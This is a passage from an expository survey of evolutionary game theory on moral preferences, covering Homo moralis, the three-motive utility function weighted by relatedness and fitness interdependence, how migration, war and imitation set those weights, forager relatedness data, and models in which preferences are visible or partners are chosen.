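Both goals satisfy Hamilton's rule at the same strategy. When b and c are both 1, populations of altruists and of universalizers would both play the uninvadable strategy. When b = 2, c = 0.01 and migration is low, an uninvadable strategy exists and is the universalizers' equilibrium, but altruists have no equilibrium. When b = −1, c = 0.5 and migration is low, no strategy is uninvadable and universalizers have no equilibrium, but altruists have one that mutants can invade. Universalizers avoid both mismatches because a small change in strategy does not affect relatedness in this game. In games where such a change does affect relatedness, universalizers can fail too. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that no simple goal works in general when selection is strong.

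There are exceptions. If all children leave home, relatedness is zero, and people who maximize their own fitness resist invasion whatever the stakes. The relatedness of siblings who interact before they disperse depends only on their parents, so universalizing with a fixed weight also resists invasion among them. But for neighbours whose families have lived side by side for generations, no fixed rule covers all games when stakes are large.

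### From fitness to material payoffs

Most everyday interactions have little effect on anyone's survival or number of children. To represent this, Alger and colleagues divide each person's material payoff into a baseline that is the same for everyone and a part that comes from the game:

(1 − δ)·π₀ + δ·π(x, y).

Weak selection is the limit as δ approaches zero, which simplifies the problem in two ways. Everyone has almost the same fitness, so strategies no longer affect how many relatives a person has nearby, and r is a constant that depends only on the population. Small changes in payoffs also have nearly proportional effects on fitness because the fitness function is smooth.

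The remaining question is how much a neighbour's gain matters compared with one's own. For pairs, fitness interdependence is

λ = −(effect of the neighbour's payoff on own fitness) / (effect of own payoff on own fitness).

λ is positive when a neighbour's gain lowers a person's own fitness. Suppose two adults live on each island, both die after one period, and each has 20 children, half of whom leave. A person's ten remaining children compete for two places with the neighbour's ten and with twenty immigrants. On average they win half a place, and the ten who leave win another half elsewhere. If the neighbour earns enough to raise two more children, one of whom stays, competition for the places at home increases and the person's fitness falls by about 0.012. If the person had raised two more instead, their fitness would have risen by about 0.087. λ is the ratio of the fall to the rise, about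 0.14. It is negative if a neighbour's gain helps, as it may when villages fight each other and richer neighbours make stronger allies.

Let πᵢ be a person's own payoff, πⱼ the neighbour's and π* the population average. To a close approximation, fitness exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to

πᵢ − λπⱼ − (1 − λ)π*.

The three coefficients add up to zero because an equal gain for everybody leaves fitness unchanged.

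Now let residents play x* and a rare mutant play z. Beside a resident, the mutant earns π(z, x*) and the neighbour earns π(x*, z). Beside another mutant, both earn π(z, z). Averaging over the two cases, and leaving out the population term because it does not depend on z, the mutant's success depends on

(1 − r)·[π(z, x*) − λπ(x*, z)] + r·(1 − λ)·π(z, z).

Mutants cannot invade if z = x* gives this expression its highest value. Residents will choose such a strategy if they rank their own strategies by the same expression. Replacing z by x and x* by y, and rearranging, gives the utility function

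(1 − λ)(1 − r)·π(x, y) + (1 − λ)r·π(x, x) + λ(1 − r)·[π(x, y) − π(y, x)].

The first term is self-interest. The second is universalization, which appears because the neighbour has the same preferences, and so makes the same choice, with probability r. The factor 1 − λ appears because a relative who shares in a gain is also a competitor, which cancels part of the benefit. The third term is the difference between one's own payoff and the neighbour's, which Alger and colleagues call a "comparison with the Joneses". Its weight includes 1 − r because two relatives who make the same choice earn the same payoff, so the difference is zero.

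If r is zero, the function reduces to π(x, y) − λπ(y, x). With λ = 0.2, a person with this function would give up one dollar to make the neighbour lose more than five. If λ is zero, the third term vanishes, leaving the function of Homo moralis with κ = r. The 2013 result is the special case in which a neighbour's income has no effect on one's own fitness.

For pairs, λ lies between −1 and 1. If λ is 1, all competition is local, so a gain shared with a relative is worth nothing and only the difference in payoffs counts. If λ is −1, a neighbour's gain helps as much as one's own, and the person values both payoffs equally. Lehmann and colleagues had already derived the same function for inherited strategies in 2015, but only for λ between 0 and 1, so their third motive was always rivalry.

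Neighbours compete whether stakes are large or small. When stakes are large, the effect of this rivalry is already part of w(x, y), which depends on both people's payoffs, so someone who cared directly about fitness would need no separate term for it. The third term appears when the same behaviour has to be expressed in terms of money or calories, and small stakes let that term have a constant weight.

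### Two games with the new motive

In the effort game, where π(x, y) = x + y − x²/2, a person with this utility function chooses

x = (1 − λ)(1 + r)/(1 − λr),

whatever the partner does. Suppose r is 0.5. With λ = 0 the person chooses 1.5, like Homo moralis. Effort falls to 1.33 when λ is 0.2, and rises to 1.8 when λ is −0.5. If λ is actually 0.2, a population of Homo moralis with κ = 0.5 still chooses 1.5, and mutants who choose 1.33 can invade it.

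When λ and r are both 0.5, people choose 1 in the effort game, as selfish people would, because the gain from universalizing and the gain from holding back the neighbour cancel out. In the coordination game with two conventions, matching on A pays 1 and matching on B pays 3. If everyone else follows A, a selfish person stays with A too. A person with the three motives gets a utility of 1 − λ from staying with A and 3r(1 − λ) from switching to B, so they switch if r is above 1/3. The value of λ makes no difference as long as it is below 1, because both partners always earn the same in this game and neither can get ahead. People with r and λ both at 0.5 therefore switch to B, as a Kantian would.

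### One utility function for every game

Proposition 4 extends the result to groups of any size and to all continuous utility functions. Under weak selection, the equilibrium strategies of a population with the three motives are exactly the uninvadable strategies. Any utility function that could lead a population to play another strategy is invadable. In larger groups, a person imagines that none, some or all of the neighbours adopt their strategy, and λ applies to the neighbours' average payoff. The article's printed general utility function omits this averaging, but the proof includes it.

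For groups larger than two, r alone does not determine the probability of each possible number of mutant neighbours. Alger and colleagues approximate these probabilities using only r and the group size. They tested the approximation in groups of five with 10,000 random combinations of survival and migration rates, and the average gap between the approximate and exact distributions was about 0.005.

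The weights r and λ depend on the population, not on the rules of any particular game. A person with the three motives can therefore apply one utility function to sharing food, cooperating on a hunt or following a convention, provided they understand how strategies lead to payoffs. This is the main benefit of assuming small stakes. The assumption also lets the model ignore risk, because only the average payoff matters when fitness responds almost proportionally to payoffs, provided the person's other income varies independently of the game.

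Alger and colleagues add that the utility function stays uninvadable if the link between strategies and payoffs changes, or the link between payoffs and fitness, as long as the matching probabilities stay the same. This is convincing for the first kind of change, since people can work out the new payoffs and apply the old weights. For the second kind, λ must also stay the same. λ measures how payoffs affect fitness, so a change in that link may alter λ even if relatedness stays the same. For instance, if higher incomes began to help people survive rather than have more children, the weight on the neighbour's payoff could change.

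### Where the argument might fail

The game has to be symmetric, but it can include different roles, many interactions at once, or interactions among only some of the islanders, as long as everyone has the same chance of being in each position. It doesn't cover lasting differences between people, and Alger points out that simple models of this kind leave out classes such as men and women or young and old. Lehmann and colleagues conjecture but have not proved that the same three motives would appear in populations with such classes. They also exclude preferences that affect how often people migrate. Someone whose tastes made them leave home would change their own relatedness to their neighbours, and weak selection alone does not prevent that.

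Alger and colleagues also assume that the population has a single resident type and meets one mutant type at a time, and that all members of a type play the same strategy. They regard this as perhaps their strongest assumption. The same equilibrium must also hold in every period on every island with the same number of mutants, so different villages cannot have different conventions, although human societies often do. Two people of the same type also cannot take different roles unless their common strategy specifies how. Akdeniz and colleagues found altruists doing better than Homo moralis in this kind of situation. Real populations also contain many types at once, and the theorem does not establish which mixtures would last. It shows only that the three motives would survive once everyone had them, not that evolution leads to them in the first place.

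Assuming equilibrium play is less of a problem for mutants than for residents. Alger and colleagues use equilibrium as a reference point and do not claim that people always play one. In the proof of Proposition 1, any strategy that rare mutants might play fails against an uninvadable resident strategy, so it does not matter whether the mutants hold correct beliefs or choose well. But the residents must have settled on an equilibrium, and some games have none. For example, Homo moralis has no equilibrium in the version of rock-paper-scissors that Alger and Weibull used to correct their earlier theorem. The three-motive function is identical to Homo moralis when λ is zero, so Proposition 4 cannot be used to predict behaviour in that game.

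Like the earlier theorems, this one identifies behaviour more firmly than motives. In the effort game with r = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, an altruist who puts a weight of 1/3 on the partner's payoff also chooses 1.33. Distinguishing the two motives requires a game like the coordination game.

The function can also be written without a comparison to the neighbour. Multiplied out, it puts weight 1 − r on one's own payoff, (1 − λ)r on the universalized payoff and −λ(1 − r) on the neighbour's payoff, so a positive λ looks like spite. Alger described the third motive this way in her lecture, as a concern for the other person's actual payoff that may be spiteful or altruistic. Both versions produce the same choices, so we cannot tell from the mathematics whether people feel envy or ill will. Unlike in inequity aversion, the weight on the neighbour's payoff is the same whether the neighbour is richer or poorer.

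### Are low stakes in a laboratory the same thing?

Economists usually test theories of social preferences with games played for small sums of money, which almost certainly have little effect on the participants' lifetime fitness. But weak selection concerns the conditions under which preferences evolved. People may bring to the laboratory a habit that formed when a great deal was at stake, such as when sharing food during a famine. If so, the theorem for small stakes would not explain the habit.

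The same preferences guide a person through thousands of minor dealings, so a slight loss in each could add up to a serious disadvantage over a lifetime. Alger and colleagues allow for many interactions in one period, but only if their combined effect on fitness is small. They consider weak selection highly relevant to minor everyday interactions. That is plausible for a single purchase or favour, but less certain for a preference that influences nearly everything a person does with others.

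If material payoff is proportional to money, the theory predicts that a person with these preferences should make the same choice for one dollar as for ten. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten multiplies all three terms of the utility function by ten, so the preferred strategy stays the same. If people's choices changed with the sum, this would count against the three-motive function with fixed weights, or against treating money as material payoff. Unchanged choices would fit the theory, but they would also fit pure selfishness, altruism with a fixed weight and the Fehr–Schmidt model, which make the same prediction.

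## How migration, war and imitation set the weights

The strength of the three motives depends on relatedness, r, and fitness interdependence, λ, which measures how much a neighbour's gain lowers one's own fitness. Both depend on how people move, die, fight and learn. Alger and colleagues calculate them for a peaceful population that inherits its preferences genetically, for one whose villages go to war, and for one in which the young copy successful adults.

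### Relatedness after competition

Suppose a person gives up a small material payoff c so that their only neighbour gains b. Measure fitness in units of what one's own payoff adds to it. The giver loses c, and a further λb because the neighbour is now a stronger competitor. The neighbour gains b, and a further λc because the giver is now a weaker one. The neighbour shares the giver's preference with probability r, so the preference spreads if r(b + λc) is greater than c + λb. This is the case when c/b is below

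R = (r − λ)/(1 − λr).

R, called scaled relatedness, is the most that a person with an uninvadable preference will give up for each unit the neighbour gains. Alger and colleagues write it as κ and show that it lies between −1 and 1 and exceeds r only when λ is negative.

In the effort game, a person with the three motives chooses an effort of (1 − λ)(1 + r)/(1 − λr), which equals 1 + R. An altruist with a = R makes the same choice, and so does Homo moralis with κ = R. If R is negative, they make less effort than a selfish person would.

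For pairs, the weights on the three motives add up to 1 − λr. Once each weight is divided by this sum, so that they total 1, R equals the weight on universalization minus the weight on comparison with the neighbour. R is therefore zero whenever these two weights are equal, even if both are large.

The table applies the formulas to villages of two adults (n = 2) where half of the young leave home, or look outside the village for someone to copy (m = 0.5).

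| Scenario | r | λ | Self-interest | Universalization | Comparison | R | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes, no adults survive | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| Genes, half of adults survive | 0.263 | 0.143 | 0.656 | 0.234 | 0.109 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Genes, war risk 0.4 | 0.143 | −0.070 | 0.908 | 0.151 | −0.059 | 0.211 | 1.211 |
| Imitation, no loyalty to parents | 0.143 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | −0.200 | 0.800 |

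### Genes: kinship and competition cancel

Suppose all adults die after one period. Two neighbours can belong to the same local lineage only if both stayed at home, which has a probability of (1 − m)², or 1/4. They then have the same parent half the time, and otherwise their parents were related with probability r. So r = ¼(½ + ½r), which gives r = 1/7. For pairs in general,

r = λ = (1 − m)²/[2 − (1 − m)²].

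The two numbers are equal because children who stay in their home group become related neighbours and also compete for the places there. Less migration strengthens both effects equally, so R stays at zero. In larger groups r and λ differ, but R is still zero. Biologists call this Taylor's cancellation result. David Sloan Wilson and colleagues noticed it in simulations in 1992, and Peter Taylor proved it for the island model that year. Taylor and others extended it to arbitrary patterns of migration between groups.

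People in this population behave selfishly when they make small adjustments, such as an extra unit of effort, but not in every choice, although Alger and colleagues describe them as purely selfish at the level of material payoffs. In the coordination game with two conventions, a person with r = λ = 1/7 switches alone if the other convention's payoff is more than seven times as high, which a selfish person would never do.

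The balance changes if some adults survive. With survival probability s, relatedness for pairs becomes

r = [(1 − m)² + s(1 − m²)]/[2 − (1 − m)² + s(1 + m²)].

If half of the adults survive, r rises to 5/19 because survivors live beside their own children. λ remains 1/7 because payoffs in this version affect only how many children people have. R is then 0.125, and it falls towards zero as groups grow or more of the young leave.

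The result also depends on whether wealth brings people more children or longer lives. The general formula in Alger and colleagues' appendix lets payoffs affect survival as well. If payoffs affect only survival, λ is 1/3. A neighbour who lives longer occupies a place that one's own child might have taken, whereas half of a neighbour's extra children would leave to compete elsewhere. With half of the adults surviving, R becomes about −0.08, so selection in the same village favours slightly ungenerous behaviour, instead of the slightly generous behaviour it favours when wealth brings more children.

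### Wars between villages

In the war scenario, no adults survive to the next period. Before anyone has children, each village has a probability ρ of being drawn into a war with another village. All the losers die. The winners take over the losers' land, have twice as many children and divide them between the two villages. The richer village is more likely to win. In the main version, a village's strength is its total material payoff, and a small gain in one person's payoff raises the village's odds of victory by the same proportion as it raises the number of that person's own children.

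War doesn't change relatedness, because it destroys or spares whole villages. It does change λ, since a prosperous neighbour is a stronger ally as well as a stronger competitor. For pairs,

λ = [(1 − m)² − ρ]/[2 − (1 − m)² + ρ].

With m = 0.5, λ changes sign at a war risk of 0.25. Below that risk people are still envious of their neighbours, and above it they wish them well. At exactly 0.25 the third motive disappears, leaving Homo moralis with κ = 1/7. This is the only risk at which the preference that Alger and Weibull derived in 2013 is exactly right.

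Scaled relatedness is

R = ρ/[ρ + 2m(2 − m)],

which is positive at any risk of war. Kinship and competition cancel in peacetime, so even a small military benefit from a neighbour's wealth makes people more generous than selfishness would. At a risk of 0.1, for example, λ is still 0.08, but R is already 0.06. At 0.4, λ is −0.07 and R is 0.21.

Alger and colleagues also consider villages whose strength depends on their weakest members. They replace the sum of payoffs with

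V = (π₁ᶜ + … + πₙᶜ)^(1/c).

When c is 1, V is the total payoff. As c becomes more negative, V approaches the payoff of the poorest member. If two villagers have payoffs of 1 and 4 and c is −1, a small gain for the poorer villager adds sixteen times as much to V as the same gain for the richer one. People who are better off may then act as if they were especially concerned about those with little. Alger and colleagues call this a Rawlsian concern, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged societies by how their worst-off members fare. The usual alternative is Jeremy Bentham's concern for the total.

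This remains a suggestion, because they do not derive a utility function for it. Their theorem for small stakes assumes that fitness responds smoothly to payoffs and that everyone's overall payoff is nearly the same, so it gives all neighbours equal weight. A special concern for the poorest would need larger inequalities, or a village whose fate can change abruptly depending on how its weakest member fares.

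### Imitation

In the cultural scenario, each adult dies and leaves one child, who copies the parent's preferences with probability s, the degree of loyalty. A disloyal child usually chooses an adult to copy, from the home village (including the parent) with probability 1 − m and from elsewhere with probability m. Richer adults are more likely to be chosen.

Relatedness follows the same formula as in the genetic scenario, with loyalty in place of survival. Competition is stronger, and for pairs it is

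λ = (1 − m)/(1 + m).

Suppose no child is loyal and a villager's neighbour becomes 10% more attractive. More children at home copy the neighbour, so the villager's expected number of imitators falls from 1 to 0.976. If the villager had become 10% more attractive instead, it would have risen to 1.074. The fall is about a third of the rise, so λ is about 1/3. A successful neighbour also draws more outsiders to the village, but these extra outsiders copy the neighbour, so nobody else benefits.

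R is −0.2, and people choose an effort of 0.8. With a loyalty of 0.5, R rises to about −0.08, but it never becomes positive as long as some children are disloyal and some of them look for a model at home. In very large groups, R approaches zero.

This scenario has no wars, and villages neither grow nor disappear, so it does not show that culture generally makes people antisocial. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* attributes cooperation to competition between culturally distinct groups, which spreads cooperative norms. Among the communities it covers, the strongest predictor of cooperation was how much groups differed in their norms about raiding. Alger and colleagues do not combine imitation with war, so their results do not show which effect would be stronger.

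### How closely related foragers are

Researchers who apply the formulas to human ancestors rely mostly on data from recent hunter-gatherers. In *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021) used interviews in 15 camps to reconstruct the family trees of foragers in the northern Philippines. The camps had an average of 18 adults. The 271 adults had an average relatedness of 0.074 to the other adults in their camp, somewhat more than between a person and a cousin's child. Their average relatedness to adults across the whole population was 0.010.

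These values seem typical. Dyble and colleagues cite a mean of 0.080 across 34 hunter-gatherer populations. *Co-father relationships among the Suruí (Paiter) of Brazil* gives 0.057 for all Suruí men alive recently and 0.02 for random pairs of men among the Ache, though neither of these two figures is for people who share a camp.

Dyble and colleagues use an invented example to show that the method of averaging matters. Suppose one community has 20 people related by 0.1, and another has 100 people related by 0.02. The average of the two communities is 0.06, but the average person's relatedness to their own community is only 0.033. The right input for the model is the average per person, whereas 0.080 is an average of groups, so it is probably too high. Groups may also be larger than the Agta camps. Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *Co-Residence Patterns in Hunter-Gatherer Societies Show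 Unique Human Social Structure*, found that the average person in 32 foraging societies lived in a band of about 28 adults.

In-laws might also count, because although they are not genetic relatives, they may be related to the same future children. When Dyble and colleagues included them on this basis, the average between adult campmates rose to 0.154. They argue that this figure is a better measure of what people gain by helping their camp. The island model gives each child only one parent, so it has no direct equivalent of in-laws.

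Genetic data offer another way to measure relatedness. Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, collected estimates of the share of genetic variation that lies between groups of foragers rather than within them. This share plays much the same role as r. Sewall Wright had guessed it would be about 0.02 in humans, but the median estimate was 0.076. The estimates range from 0.007 between camps of the !Kung in southern Africa to 0.170 between native Siberian populations, partly because some compare neighbouring camps and others compare distant peoples. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* reports work by Langergraber and colleagues which found that genetic differences between groups are about as large in chimpanzees as in humans. High relatedness within groups therefore can't by itself explain why humans cooperate more.

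### How common war was

The war risk is harder to estimate. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, gathered 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates of the share of adult deaths due to war, counting ambushes and revenge killings between groups as well as battles. The estimates averaged 14% and ranged from zero at a site in Niger to 46% at one in Nubia.

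Bowles then converted these deaths into an equivalent number of wars in which the winners wipe out the losing group and take its land, much as in the model of Alger and colleagues. A group loses half its wars on average, so the risk of such a war in each generation is twice the share of deaths, or 0.28. His 2006 article had used a lower risk of 1/7, which was based on territory gained and lost and left out war casualties.

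Bowles says the data might mislead in either direction. Archaeologists may be more likely to study and publish burials that show signs of violence, and they often can't tell a killing by outsiders from a murder within the group. But many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Of the arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated in soldiers during the Indian Wars, fewer than a third involved an arrow striking bone. Contact with farmers or states had affected some of the recent foragers.

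Researchers disagree about whether such figures are evidence about the distant past. Glowacki's *Myths About the Evolution of War* describes a debate between those who think war is ancient and probably shaped human evolution and those who think it is a recent development. Supporters of an ancient origin point to lethal raids by chimpanzees. Their opponents point to bonobos, whose groups can be friendly and are not known to kill each other's members. Even if war was frequent, that would not prove it led humans to cooperate. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes other possible explanations, such as the need for help in raising children and finding food.

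### The weights these figures imply

For groups of any size, scaled relatedness is

R = [r − λ(1 + (n − 2)r)/(n − 1)]/(1 − λr).

The extra terms appear because a gain for one neighbour also increases the competition the others face, and some of them are the giver's relatives. The table applies the formulas to a village with the Agta averages, n = 18 and r = 0.074. That relatedness requires about 23% of the young to leave or look elsewhere, or about 34% if half of the adults survive. The last column shows effort in the group version of the effort game, where the best common effort is now 18.

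| Village of 18 adults | λ | R | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, no adults survive | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| Peace, half of adults survive | 0.43 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| War risk 1/7 | −0.63 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| War risk 0.28 | −1.65 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| Imitation, no loyalty | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.6 |

λ can be below −1 here because it measures the effect of an equal gain by all 17 neighbours. It changes sign at a war risk of only about 0.07, so even Bowles's lower estimate implies goodwill towards neighbours. If war was rare for most of human evolution, the same formulas predict considerable rivalry and behaviour that is close to selfish on balance.

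The war rows depend heavily on the assumption that a village's strength is its total payoff. Under that assumption, one person's extra income improves the odds of victory as much in a village of 18 as in a village of 2. If strength depended on the average payoff instead, a war risk of 0.28 would give an R of only about 0.02 and a λ of 0.44, and no risk of war, however high, would make λ negative. Bowles faces a similar gap in his model, which requires an estimate of how much each additional altruist improves a group's chances in war. He concludes that there is no way to estimate this for hunter-gatherers and tries different values.

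It is also unclear which groups fought each other. Bowles thinks prehistoric wars were probably most common along the borders between peoples who spoke different languages, and he treats several bands as a single side. But the Agta are much more closely related to their campmates than to the population as a whole. If whole peoples fought, the relatedness of campmates would be the wrong number to combine with the risk of war, and the model would need one level of grouping for everyday life and another for war.

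## Whether the result survives when preferences can be seen

All of these weights rest on the assumption that preferences are private. In a rival account of morality, moral people do well because others can recognize them as moral.

### Morality as a commitment

*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) illustrates the idea with a trust game. One player, the trustor, has 3 euros and can keep them or hand them to the other player, the trustee. Money handed over doubles, and the trustee can then return 0, 2, 4 or 6 euros. A selfish trustee would return nothing, so a trustor who expects selfishness keeps the 3 euros and the trustee gets nothing. But if the trustor knows that the trustee would feel bad about returning less than 4 euros, the trustor hands over the money and gets 4 back. Returning the money costs the trustee 4 euros, but being disposed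 to return it leaves the trustee with 2 euros instead of nothing.

Thomas Schelling introduced this idea of commitment in 1960, and Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that moral emotions make commitments credible. A visible commitment can change how an existing partner behaves. It can also attract new partners, since a trustor with a choice of trustees should pick the one who will return the money. Neither effect requires the two people to be related or to meet again.

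The account covers hostile motives as well as kind ones. Suppose one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. If the proposer knows that the other will reject anything less than half, the proposer does best to offer half. Commitment also gives people a reason to value sincere friends. Suppose two people each have an even chance of getting 3 or nothing, and a lucky one can help an unlucky one so that both end up with 2. Once the results are known, the lucky one loses by helping. But two people committed to helping average 1.75 each, compared with 1.5 if they never help.

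The trust game is a hard case for Homo moralis. When a player chooses a plan for both roles before learning which one they will have, universalizing gives them a reason to hand over the money, because it doubles. It gives them no reason to return any, because that only moves money from one role to the other. The three-motive function has the same difficulty, unless a euro adds more to a poor player's payoff than to a rich one's.

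Some evidence suggests that people can detect commitment. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment in which observers saw only photographs of the participants and still did better than chance at guessing who had rejected an unfair offer. They also describe a study by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which one player could invest 60 kronor, which turned into 100, and the other player then proposed how to divide it. More people invested when the second player could make promises, and the second players kept their promises.

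The account is vulnerable to deception, because a trustee who seems committed but isn't gets the 6 euros and keeps them. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that such fakers would disrupt a population of genuinely committed people, and they expect a never-ending contest between the two. They suggest leaving aside how credible commitment is possible, because people's behaviour in experiments indicates that they can commit credibly. But people may return money for other reasons, so this assumes part of what the account has to explain.

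Khan (2025), in *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, relies mainly on reputation, because people can lie about their values. Someone who says in public that an action is wrong risks losing future partners if they then do it. In Khan's version of the stag hunt, a hunter who has committed to the stag gets 2 less from hunting hare, which makes the stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Reputation thus largely replaces the inner moral motive in the other models.

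### How visibility changes the degree of morality

In the effort game, visibility makes no difference, because nobody's best effort depends on what the partner does. Suppose instead that each person's effort makes the other's more productive:

π(x, y) = x + y + xy/4 − x²/2

A selfish player now chooses effort 1 + y/4 when its partner chooses y. Two selfish partners each choose 1.33 and earn 2.22. Suppose a rare Homo moralis with κ = 0.2 enters this population under random matching. If its preferences are hidden, its partners stay at 1.33, while it chooses 1.63 and earns 2.18, less than the residents' 2.22. If its partners can see its preferences, they expect more effort from it and raise their own to 1.41. It then chooses 1.65 and earns 2.28. Its partners earn even more, 2.64, but selfish players hardly ever meet a mutant while mutants are rare, so their average stays near 2.22 and the mutant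 type spreads.

The effect reverses if xy/4 is subtracted, so that one person's effort makes the other's less productive. Selfish partners then work less in response when they can see that a mutant has Homo moralis preferences. The mutant earns 1.08, less than the 1.11 it would earn if its preferences were hidden and the 1.12 that a selfish resident earns. Economists call efforts strategic complements in the first game and strategic substitutes in the second.

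In *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions* (2023), Alger and Lehmann work out what this means for morality when neighbours may be related. They let the degree of morality κ evolve in a population of pairs who apply the Homo moralis formula to fitness instead of material payoff. When preferences are hidden, the stable κ equals relatedness r, as before. They also find that, as long as people's behaviour has little effect on how closely related neighbours are, selection on small mutations moves κ towards r from nearby values, which the earlier theorems left open.

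When preferences are visible, selection instead balances at

κ = (r + q)/(1 + qr).

Here q is how much a partner's effort changes per unit increase in the effort of a slightly more moral mutant. If the formula gives a negative number, κ is 0. For half-siblings (r = 0.25), with fitness proportional to payoff, κ is 0.25 in both of the games above when preferences are hidden. With visible preferences, it rises to about 0.42 if efforts are complements and falls to 0 if they are substitutes. Pure universalizers (κ = 1) are never stable in this setting.

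The mixture of self-interest and morality can survive when preferences are visible, but the weight on morality is no longer the same in every game, because it now depends on how partners respond. Alger and Lehmann also found no general conditions under which the balance point resists invasion, and they can't rule out populations that split into more and less moral types.

It is still unknown whether the third motive, a separate concern for the neighbour's payoff, survives when preferences can be seen. Alger and Lehmann's model does not include this motive because they define preferences over fitness. They leave the same analysis for preferences over material payoffs to future research.

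### Recognizing one's own kind

People who can see each other's preferences might also adjust their own depending on their partner. Alger and Lehmann give each type two degrees of morality, one for partners of the same type and one for everyone else. A type can then resist invasion if it is a pure universalizer towards its own kind and less moral towards others. Two residents earn the most that any two people can earn by acting alike. A mutant who meets a resident misses out on this cooperation, and mutants who meet each other cannot do better than residents. This holds at any level of relatedness.

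Many different types can be uninvadable. In one of Alger and Lehmann's examples, a pure universalizer towards its own kind is uninvadable with any weight below about 0.6 towards others. A type with a weight of about 0.22 towards others is uninvadable with any weight above about 0.5 towards its own kind. Mutants start at such a disadvantage that residents can resist them even with weights somewhat different from the best ones. Alger and Lehmann could not determine which of these types evolution would reach.

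Populations in which each person has a single degree of morality, κ, could also be unstable when people can see each other's preferences. Alger and Lehmann tested these populations only against mutants with a different κ. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that inefficient populations are unstable if any preference can arise and everyone can see it. Mutants can behave like residents when they meet residents but cooperate fully when they meet each other, a strategy called a secret handshake. With κ below 1, people in the complements game work less than would be best for both, so such mutants could invade.

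### When people choose their partners

In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Ziwei Wang and Jiabin Wu let preferences determine who pairs with whom. Partners can agree on how to play and can toss a coin to assign roles, but each must want to keep to the agreement. An outcome is stable if no two people would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. Wang and Wu then ask which type earns at least as much as any rival, however common the rival is.

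In one of the paper's games, two players who both insist on their own way earn 3 each. If only one gives way, that player earns 2 and the other earns 8. A selfish player always earns more by insisting, so two selfish players earn 3 each. People who care only about the total are willing to give way, but they don't mind always being the one who does, so a partner can exploit them.

Two kinds of preference avoid both problems when types are visible. "Morally constrained selfish" people value their own payoff, but only if the pair's total is as high as possible. They accept the coin toss and average 5. If a partner always takes the 8, they leave and pair up with somebody like themselves. They end up with an equal division on average, although equality is not one of their goals. "Parochial efficient" people value the pair's total payoff when the partner is of their own type and get no utility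 from other partners.

When types are hidden, only the parochial preference keeps its advantage in every game. In another example, a morally constrained person gets 2 and could average 3 by switching to a partner of their own kind and sharing roles. But an offer to switch may also attract impostors. If fewer than half of the potential partners are genuine, the expected utility of switching falls below 2, so the person stays with their present partner. A parochial person in the same position gets no utility from the present partner, so they lose nothing by leaving.

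Both types resemble Homo moralis in combining self-interest, or loyalty to one's own kind, with a moral concern. But their moral concern is to maximize the pair's total payoff, which may require the partners to act differently. This avoids the waste that Akdeniz and colleagues identified in their game with a worker and a rester. Both types also put one concern strictly before the other. Wang and Wu show that any type that places a fixed weight between 0 and 1 on its partner's payoff loses out in at least one game.

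The 2013 theorem takes assortativity as given, but this model explains it as a result of people's choices. The explanation relies on generous assumptions. People lose nothing by finding or changing partners, and parochial people's utility depends on a trait of their partner that they may not be able to observe. The winning preference is also much narrower than a Kantian rule for everyone, since people who hold it place no value on dealings with outsiders.

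### Preferences that have to earn their keep

People can also ignore what they see of others' preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, study this in a game with payoffs

π(x, y) = x(ey + 1 − x),

where a positive e means that the partner's action helps and a negative e that it harms. If everyone maximizes some utility function and can see everyone else's, the stable weight on the partner's payoff is e/(2 − e). This is an altruistic 1/3 when e = 0.5 and a spiteful −0.2 when e = −0.5. Both preferences pay because they change the partner's behaviour, so they gain nothing from a partner who always does the same thing.

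When DiGiovanni and colleagues allow players who always take the same action, altruism and spite are no longer the only stable outcomes. A population that always plays the selfish equilibrium can also persist, and in a single game it is the only stable one if calculating reduces a player's payoff even slightly. Homo moralis would face a similar problem in a single game even if preferences were hidden, because someone who always chose the same effort out of habit would earn as much without the loss from calculating.

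Altruism and spite returned in the simulations with two games and costly habits. An even mixture of games with e = 0.5 and e = −0.5 produced mild altruism. When one game was strongly harmful (e = −0.75) and the other slightly helpful (e = 0.05), spite evolved even when the harmful game made up only about a tenth of all play.

In these simulations, the penalty for each rule was 100 to 200 times the penalty for calculating best replies. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistically large but argue that people must spend effort learning each habit and recognizing when it applies, whereas they acquire the ability to reason only once. Penalizing complexity also makes the secret handshake less of a threat, because a mutant needs a more complex rule to treat residents and fellow mutants differently. The simulations don't include Homo moralis or assortative matching,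 so they don't show whether universalization would save enough effort to survive.

### Are humans the species the theory predicts?

Akdeniz and colleagues test the hidden-preference account by comparing species. If morality comes from assortativity combined with ignorance of others' motives, it should appear first in species with a lot of both. Humans don't stand out for either. Genetic differences between human groups are similar to those between groups of other primates. Humans do recognize more kinds of relatives than chimpanzees, whose males favour maternal brothers but not paternal ones. However, humans are also exceptionally good at working out what others want.

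The two conditions also tend not to hold together in human life. People know the motives of their relatives and friends best, and these are also the people most likely to share their inherited preferences. They know least about strangers, to whom they are hardly related, yet their morality extends to strangers too. Akdeniz and van Veelen think that commitment fits the comparison with other species better. Humans make a living through plans that take time and depend on other people, so they have more to gain than other species from showing that they won't take advantage of a partner halfway through.

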